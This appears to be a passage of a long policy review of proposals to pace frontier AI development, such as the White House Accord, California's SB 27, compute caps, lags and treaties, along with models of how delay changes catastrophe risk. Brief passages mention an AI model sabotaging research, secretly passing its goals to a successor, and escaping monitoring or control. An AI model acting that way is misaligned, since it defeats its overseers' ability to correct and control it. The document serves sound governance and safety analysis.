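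A constant gap of this size would delay the forecasts without overturning them. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at 3.6 months each, and a factor of 41 adds about another month. A superhuman AI researcher in 2029 instead of 2027 would still be early. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, but if the trend continued, time horizons would become less useful for forecasting when AI could do real research unaided.

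### When ideas get harder to find

AI's contribution to research leads to an explosion only if it grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose each step of progress takes 40% more work than the one before. If each step also makes AI-assisted researchers 60% more productive, the next step takes about 12% less time, and progress keeps accelerating. If it makes them only 20% more productive, the next step takes about 17% longer, and progress slows.

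The evidence since October 2025 mildly supports the expectation of an intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Davidson examines each part of the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research, and finds that a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful research labour, much larger than Davidson had expected. More research effort also brought slightly more progress than expected. But part of that progress may have come from easy ideas in reinforcement learning, a newly opened field, and those ideas will run out. Hiring and spending on AI use can't grow indefinitely either. dprkay estimates that in August the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were spending about $7,500 a day on AI at list prices, after doubling their use in about five weeks.

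Davidson concludes that METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. That puts Davidson between Lifland and colleagues and the more sceptical Erdil. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and thinks people are not ready for that either.

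## Proposals to slow training and deployment

A workable slowdown needs a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. The rule has to specify what companies must stop doing, when the limit starts and ends, and who enforces it. The document that the leading American developers have signed contains no limit on speed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

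*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

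An auditor would therefore check whether a company's controls work, not how fast its models are improving, so a company could double the pace of its research and still comply. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although its signatories accept that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

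*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to think it was enough and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with the access of an employee. That comparison is generous, because according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company only agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which an occasional visit might satisfy.

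### Four options for a single country

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose four rules that the American government could impose without waiting for a treaty. They suggest starting with the simplest and moving on to better ones that are harder to administer, and they think the government could begin today with very little preparation.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, which would forbid companies from improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use all their compute to run finished models for customers. An inspector would then only need to check whether any chips were doing something else. The pause would end once the government had prepared a rule allowing training to resume.

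The next option requires companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. In one example, a company must use at least 70% to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. If the company had been using 60% to make models more capable, that share would fall to at most a twelfth of its former size.

Companies would be tempted to label ordinary research as safety research, and the two are often hard to tell apart. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether the research was about safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors. The drawback is that foreign competitors could read the published work too. The government would also test the companies'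 models regularly, partly on private benchmarks that are harder to game, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

The third option is a lag. A company could train and sell any model, but for AI research it could use only models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. If each model could build a better successor in one month, a nine-month lag would lengthen each generation from one month to ten, provided that older models couldn't build the same successor. The lag would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or secretly give its successor its own goals. Enforcing a lag is harder than counting chips, because an inspector has to know which model helped with which piece of research.

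The last option is to limit risk directly, for example to less than 1% existential risk per company per month. Outside assessors would estimate this risk, which is the catastrophe hazard in Gan's model. Lifland and colleagues consider such a limit the best rule if a government can run it well. A company would have a reason to choose a safer method even if that method were ten times less efficient, and the company could move quickly whenever it had strong evidence of safety.

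But 1% a month is a loose limit. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would create about an 11% chance of catastrophe, and five such companies would together create about a 45% chance if their risks were independent. The 1% figure is only an example, and a government could choose a lower one. Measurement is a harder problem, because nobody knows how to estimate such a risk to within a percentage point. Lifland and colleagues admit that the rule is vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government because the risk estimates are subjective.

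All four options would impose burdens before anyone had proved that automated research is dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a conditional version. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but somebody has to notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold. That could be hard, given how uncertain METR's estimate for Anthropic remained after eleven weeks of access.

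### Amodei's principles and the dispute over regulatory capture

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements. Three of them, risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, would mainly give outsiders more information. The other two, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for frontier AI development as a whole, would restrict companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal goes well beyond the published test results, risk reports and independent evaluations that Amodei called for in June.

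The 90-day wait is short compared with the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. The time horizons METR measures now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company that waited 90 days would be doing its research with models whose time horizons were a little over half as long as the newest model's. With a nine-month lag, they would be less than a fifth as long. The 90-day wait would matter much more if AI became able to build its successor in a few weeks, which is the situation Amodei most wants to prevent.

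Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. The concern is reasonable, since audits and risk assessments cost a start-up proportionally more than they cost Anthropic, and Amodei wants the law to require things Anthropic already does.

The accusation doesn't fit the waiting period well, because the wait most hurts whichever company has the best model. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies from the rules. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to set an example for others to copy, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead to do so. Companies can still gain from rules that slow them down. For example, if a law limits research to a fixed percentage of compute, the company with the most chips keeps its advantage.

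Others criticise Amodei for trusting companies too much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the AI industry design its own regulation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that evaluators paid as much as Anthropic's engineers would probably be funded by people with a stake in Anthropic, while those paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

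Karpf was objecting to Amodei's September essay. In the November essay, Amodei answers part of the objection by asking for legislation instead of relying on promises, but he doesn't settle who pays the evaluators. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports Karpf's point about power, because the company decided what the public could read.

### The bills before Congress

The government could address Karpf's objection by employing the evaluators itself. This is part of the SAFE AI Act, one of three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

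Federal proposals differ in how much they would slow AI companies down. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating the pace of development, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

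A rule that covers only release does not prevent recursive self-improvement. A company with a model good enough to do most of its research might wait six months for approval to release it. In the meantime, it could run thousands of copies on its own chips to design and train a successor. By the time the regulator decides on the first model, the company may have two or three better ones. The rule could even speed this up, because chips that would otherwise have served customers would be free for research.

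Companies are using more and more compute to run models. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for governance depend heavily on whether this compute improves what customers receive or goes into training better models inside the company. A regulator who sees only released products can't tell which is happening.

Rules on releasing models are still useful against other dangers. They can keep a model that is good at designing weapons away from criminals, and they make it harder for foreign companies to distil a model (train their own models on its answers). But a government worried about loss of control needs inspectors who can see what a company does with its models before selling them.

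### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill of this kind in California on 8 December 2026. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let companies sell a new model immediately but restrict how they use it internally. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they also list many faults in it.

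From April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of compute that a company may spend on frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also bar the company from using a model to automate frontier research for a set period after the model's weights last changed. During that period, the company could still train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the period.

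In August, Lifland and colleagues advised choosing either minimum compute shares or a lag. They now think a cap and a lag work well together, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag matters more once AI does most of the research. They think the bill might, very optimistically, gain about a year.

SB 27 applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. The lag also covers only models above that compute threshold. Lifland and colleagues consider this the most serious loophole, since companies could do their research with smaller, exempt models.

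Barnett's estimates of algorithmic progress show how large the loophole could be. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a new model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations matches one from nine months earlier that used about twice as many. If it falls by a factor of 60, the new model matches one that used about 22 times as many. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for a new exempt model to beat the older models allowed under a lag of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

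A large developer could also get around the rules by leaving the research to a start-up. The start-up could use the developer's newest model without any lag, and its work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then obtain the results.

Enforcement would be weak at first. Companies would publish reports on their models' capabilities, how much AI speeds up their staff and how they divide their compute. Independent checks of these reports would start only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and until then the regulator couldn't conduct its own audits. Each company could also choose how to count operations, and would naturally pick a method that made its research share look small.

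The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. At $1 million a day, breaking one rule for a year would cost $365 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July, so the fine would be a weak deterrent unless legislators set a high enough percentage.

Several of these faults are easy to correct because the bill still has blanks. From July 2027, the bill would also let the California Office of Emergency Services limit AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. These powers could make up for a badly chosen cap if the office had enough information to use them.

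### The employees' letter and a draft treaty

A law in one state or country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Lifland and colleagues, they asked the American government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, though people often describe the letter as a call to do so. It was probably easier to sign because the request does not yet limit anything.

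The most detailed draft of a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop development before AI can automate AI research. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

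SB 27 exempts models below a certain size, and the ban would start at a tenth of that size. It would be illegal to train a model with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. The coalition could change the thresholds, and the halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

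Inspectors would have to locate the world's AI chips and check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the cluster would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a developer couldn't use it to do large training runs quickly in secret.

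Fixed limits on training weaken as methods improve. Companies can also get better answers from a finished model by spending more compute on running it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, studies how this affects the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research on algorithms as well, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. This is the most intrusive part of the plan. Inspectors would find it much harder to learn what a small group of researchers is working on than to count chips.

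Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against violators, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up beneficial AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they don't think anyone is on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. They also say governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement.

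### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different agreement in a fictional scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends this plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Its members would prefer a deal before 2029, since they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

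Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments track down nearly all AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when they stop at AI roughly as capable as the most gifted humans. They then put a huge number of these systems to work on alignment in guarded data centres.

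In the story, development restarts around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, but Astral Codex Ten would accept a wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

Plan A makes all AI research public, while Scher and colleagues would forbid the most dangerous parts of it. Publication lets each side see what the other is doing and helps dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so no single company gains enormous power. But it also spreads methods that make secret projects easier, so the plan depends much more on controlling chips.

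The deeper disagreement is over whether people can safely get useful alignment research from AI that they don't yet trust. Plan A depends on this being possible. It would gain an enormous research workforce if safeguards and monitoring can contain systems as clever as the best humans, but if they can't, it would allow companies to build the systems it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier because an AI that can automate AI research could trigger a rapid and uncontrollable rise in capabilities.

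The main proposals restrict quite different activities:

| Proposal | Training | Internal use for AI research | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies monitor it | No speed limit | Companies monitor it |
| Temporary pause | No gains in frontier capability | None that improves frontier models | Existing models allowed |
| Minimum compute shares | Shares the remaining 5% of compute | Shares the same 5%, apart from published safety work | At least 70% of compute |
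| Nine-month lag | Allowed | Only older models | Allowed immediately |
| Monthly risk limit | Allowed if risk stays low | Allowed if risk stays low | Allowed if risk stays low |
| Amodei's principles | Government can block risky runs | Wait of 60 to 90 days for much stronger models | Testing and risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act's approval rule | Not covered | Not covered | Needs approval |
| SB 27 | Within a cap on research compute | Cap and lag | Allowed immediately |
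| Scher and colleagues | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Dangerous research banned | Existing models allowed |
| Plan A | Up to a shared, rising ceiling | Public and monitored | Allowed up to the ceiling |

### What a slowdown would cost

IFP warns governments against slowing AI lightly, because more advanced systems could bring faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. A long halt would give up the most of these benefits. Under SB 27, by contrast, customers would get each new model as soon as the company was ready to sell it, so they would lose only what faster research could have added to later models.

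Astral Codex Ten replies that even a slowed-down AI would transform the world faster than most opponents of regulation expect. In Plan A, the economy grows by more than 100% a year in the 2030s, and AI cures cancer by 2035. Nobody has seen growth like that, so the promise depends on the forecast being right. Astral Codex Ten concedes that its whole argument is mistaken if AI will bring only modest innovations in the 2040s. In that case, though, the benefits delayed by the slowdown would also be much smaller.

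Moving too slowly is also dangerous, partly because an international agreement might not last. The arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project assumes that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project using them might reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to train. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues would wait longer, and would restrict research to make that possible.

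Many supporters of a long halt would regard SB 27 or a 90-day wait as far too weak. Lifland and colleagues partly agree, fearing that even an improved SB 27 would provide too little delay, too late. They support it anyway because a year could allow time for safety research and for negotiating something stronger. Scher and colleagues likewise include a version of their treaty that governments would introduce in stages. A weak law could also create a false sense of security, but it would at least require companies to start measuring how they use their compute. Every stricter proposal except an outright ban on large training runs needs much the same information.

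## Models of how much safety a slowdown buys

A slowdown buys safety only if it makes AI capability advance more slowly and the extra time makes the resulting systems less dangerous. A rule could slow progress without making the systems any less dangerous. Most of the research deals with only one of these conditions.

### Does less compute mean slower progress?

Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) explains this with a simple model, in which an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute and on how good the training methods are. Methods improve as companies spend more compute on experiments, though good ideas may get harder to find. The model implies that time horizons grow in proportion to research compute,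 so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

Halving the growth of compute would stretch the latest doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months and move the date for year-long tasks from mid-2028 to spring 2030. A government could gain almost two years this way while still letting companies add compute.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that come in several sizes trained with the same methods. Within each family, time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute over a roughly ten-thousandfold range, levelling off a little at the top. This supports the link between compute and capability when methods stay the same, but does not show whether better methods also depend on compute.

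The model assumes that they depend on nothing else, including researchers' time, so AI in the model can't speed up progress by doing research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, and that their forecasts hold only until one begins. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the assumption, although compute for experiments may have grown faster.

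An appendix adds researchers to the model, which changes the result a lot. Suppose that better methods supply half of all progress, that labour and experiments contribute equally to finding them, and that both used to grow as fast as training compute. If compute growth then halves while labour grows as before, progress continues at 63% of its old rate instead of 50%. With the same cut in compute growth, progress does not slow at all if AI makes research labour grow two and a half times as fast as it used to.

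### The catalogue of innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests that compute limits do little to hold back better methods. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that went into the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much computation the original experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had, then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps.

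Even very strict caps would have blocked only about half of the innovations, whether they limited computation to the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or limited researchers to eight H100 chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep twice as many chips without monitoring. The researchers who invented the transformer used one machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model.

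The two studies differ more on how strict a cap must be than on its effect. If the blocked innovations were as valuable as the others, losing half of all innovations would halve the growth rate, cutting the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to about 1.7-fold. But Barnett gets that result by holding every researcher to a 2019 level of compute, whereas Whitfill and colleagues get it with compute still growing quickly.

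Much of this difference comes from what each study counts. Barnett includes only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced an innovation, and leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. If a company runs a hundred small experiments for every one that works, the search uses far more compute than the successful experiment alone. A cap on the size of each training run would hardly affect that search, but a cut in the company's total research compute would. This is a reason to prefer a rule like SB 27's cap on research compute to a limit on single training runs.

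Caps may also become more effective. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues until 2028, the typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ operations and the typical research team will have about 1,000 H100s. But researchers may be using more computation because they have more, and could manage with less if they had to. The catalogue also leaves out reinforcement learning and companies' secret methods, which have probably driven much of the recent progress.

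### How a fixed cap wears down

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rate that Barnett uses. At the threefold rate, a developer capped at 10²⁴ operations could train a model after one year that would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations with today's methods, and after two years one that would take 9 × 10²⁴. After a little over four years, the largest legal training run could produce a model that would take 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the cap. Reaching that point would take more than eight years if a ban on larger experiments halved the pace of algorithmic progress. It would take a little over one year at the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, which is sixtyfold a year.

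Training DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute as the draft treaty allows. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, developers could match that model within the limit about fifteen months after its release. The treaty would therefore forbid repeating the original training run, but probably not training an equally capable new model.

To keep capability from rising, governments would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year. In about four years, it would fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²², the size below which Scher and colleagues require no approval. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller groups of chips.

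### How delay could reduce risk

Gan models how the danger during takeoff changes if a rule slows the growth of AI capabilities. Takeoff here is the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and top-expert-dominating AI. In the model, a single developer divides its compute between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer.

The hazard comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Slowing down therefore increases the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

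Researchers can reduce both by building up a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, over time. This stock multiplies every hazard by *e*^(−*S*), so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard from the current model and from every later one.

The monthly hazards add up to a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is *P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*). In Gan's main scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Halving every hazard would lower that chance to 50%, and halving them again would lower it to about 29%.

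At full speed, three quarters of the total hazard comes in the final three months, when capability rises through the entire upper half of its range. The hazard starts at about 0.5% a month, but by the last day it is so high that one more month at that level would carry a 70% risk.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

In this scenario, the regulator caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises to delay each milestone by no more than a year, because a rival could catch up during a longer delay. The calculation below shows how productive safety research must be for the regulator to stay within both limits.

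| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final model's state hazard compared with the ceiling | 2.82 ÷ 0.0492 | 57 times too high |
| Halvings needed | log₂ 57 | 5.8 |
| Time per halving, with all compute on safety | Assumed productivity | 2.9 months |
| Shortest time to make the final model safe enough | 5.8 × 2.9 months | About 17 months |
| Time available | 18 + 12 months | 30 months |
| Lowest productivity that could work | 17.2 ÷ 30 | 0.57 of the assumed level |

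If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the safety work takes at least about 34 months, so no rule can meet both the safety requirement and the 30-month limit. Meeting both would require at least 0.57 of the assumed productivity. The real minimum is higher, because that figure assumes the developer spends all its compute on safety for the full 30 months, which leaves none for building the final model.

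Gan therefore describes a plan that a developer could carry out. For the first year, the developer builds no models more capable than those it already has and uses all its compute for safety research. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at that level of productivity and 2% at the assumed level.

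Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which no company would accept voluntarily. At the assumed productivity, a cheaper version spends seven and a half months on safety alone, then gives 39% of compute to customers. The risk would be 8%, and customers would lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years, though about half over the first two.

Keeping to the ceiling doesn't guarantee results this good. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plans do better because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. To guarantee similar results, a law would need to set a much lower monthly ceiling or also limit the total risk.

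When the productivity of safety research is uncertain, a regulator can guarantee a limit on risk or the length of the delay, but not both. In Gan's simulations, a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the risk ceiling takes an extra 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If rules instead fix how a company divides its compute, the delay is known in advance, but the risk depends on how well safety research goes.

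Gan also compared several rules in ten versions of the model, which differ in how safety research works and how long the danger lasts:

| Rule, with about a year of delay | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | From 36 points lower to 12 points higher |
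| Ceiling on monthly hazard | From 74 points lower to 24 points higher |

The rules that move compute into safety research early are the most reliable. The lag and the ceiling slow AI development mostly in its later stages, when the models are already dangerous to keep running.

### Pauses that teach nothing

A year's pause doesn't necessarily make AI safer. If researchers learn nothing useful during it, the existing model runs for another year, and the developer still has to take every dangerous step afterwards. In Gan's model, with compute held constant, such a pause can only raise the risk. Slowing down also raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing. The minimum compute shares then add about 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the lag adds about 17.

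If the developer keeps adding chips during the pause, it has more when it resumes and moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels of capability. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff period by only about five months. The early model's state hazard is so low that the wait adds just 0.03 to the total hazard, while the faster finish removes 0.20. The chance of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything during the pause. A pause that starts after about the thirteenth month raises the risk.

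Other researchers see the same faster restart as a danger, which they call compute overhang. Lifland and colleagues warn that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate if researchers keep making them during a pause on training.

The disagreement is over whether large steps become more dangerous when they follow one another quickly. Gan assumes that they don't, so crossing the whole range of capability in a week carries no more step hazard than crossing it in ten years. That is hard to believe, because less time between models gives people fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong. Having more of those chances is one of the main reasons for wanting a slowdown. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if faster steps were disproportionately dangerous, so the 5-point benefit is a weak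 argument for pausing.

Overhang is also partly avoidable, because a government can limit how fast development resumes. Gan's plan does this by letting the developer use only an eighth of its compute to make models more capable. A pause is much riskier if it ends with the removal of all limits, or if it ends because an agreement has collapsed and everyone is racing to use their spare chips.

### Early or late?

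A month of pausing is worthwhile if the knowledge gained removes more future hazard than the wait adds. At the start of Gan's scenario, one month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge, and the total hazard ahead is 1.386. The benefit is the product of the two, about 0.119, while the wait adds only 0.002. By the sixteenth month, the current model is so dangerous and so little hazard remains ahead that another month of waiting does more harm than good.

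Lifland and colleagues prefer to slow down late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI can help more with alignment research. Gan tested this idea by assuming that the productivity of safety research triples as models improve and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time for a year's pause then moves from the start to about the ninth month, but pausing then leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 30% left by an immediate pause.

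That is a small benefit for a pause that would be hard to time. A regulator would have to recognise the right moment within a period of only 18 months, and starting several months late could make the pause useless or harmful. A late pause is better only if researchers can learn far more from the later models than they do in Gan's example.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody estimated the main inputs from data. Lifland and colleagues offered the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% risk and the three companies "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain. The one-year allowable delay is their estimate of the catch-up time.

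The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same example. Lifland and colleagues guessed that a well-run system of risk limits could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce it, a month of ordinary safety research must remove about 8% of all later hazard. Citing the model as evidence that a year's pause cuts the risk to 40% would be circular, because that effect was an input.

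The required productivity of 0.57 means that if the full-speed risk is 75%, a year of ordinary safety research must be able to reduce it to roughly 55% or less. Some alignment researchers would find that easy to believe, but probably not Scher and colleagues, who think nobody is on track to solve alignment.

Some other inputs matter less. Many people think the full-speed risk is well below 75%. In 2022, for example, Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. But if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, the final model is still 57 times over it and the requirement is still 0.57. A takeoff period of 36 months lowers the requirement only to 0.50.

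Productivity is the important unknown, and nobody has measured it. Researchers can count how often an AI system misbehaves in tests, but they don't know how much a fall in that number lowers the chance of losing control. Gan concludes that this measurement would make a joint promise feasible. Until then, the model is better for finding inconsistent promises than for predicting what a slowdown will achieve.

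### The cost of waiting

If advanced AI could save lives, delaying it would also let people die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition, for whom surgery is dangerous but refusing it is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people would live an average of 40 more years without it, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when the risk is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years,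 it would fall to about 33%.

Few people who want a slowdown propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's models of timing are more relevant. In these, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and people keep dying in the meantime. Tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best waiting time for a range of assumptions. These figures come from a version that values each future year of life 3% less than the one before:

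| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7.5 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 29 years | 11 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 76 years | 16 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are shorter if life after superintelligence is also much better, but the pattern stays the same. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a high initial risk usually justifies waiting for years. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause lowers the risk from 75% to about 40%. If the risk kept falling by about 47% a year, Bostrom's formula without discounting would give a wait of about 4.8 years, by which time the risk would be about 4%. That is much longer than the year that Lifland and colleagues think the United States could spare if it paused alone.

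A short delay also does little harm in this model. Waiting one year is worthwhile if it lowers a 75% risk to 74.4%, or a 5% risk to 2.7%. Even this overstates the harm of waiting, because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, when the real figure is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day). The argument is therefore strong against an indefinite ban, but it is weak against a one-year slowdown unless the risk is already low or safety research is nearly useless.

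Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, researchers could study the real system and use it to help with safety work, so safety should improve fastest in the first weeks and months. Like a rule that covers only release, the pause would come too late if the greatest danger comes from developing the system and using it inside the company.

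Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to military projects or less careful developers. Enforcement could require a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These risks are good reasons to limit a pause in advance and decide how it will end, though Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is.

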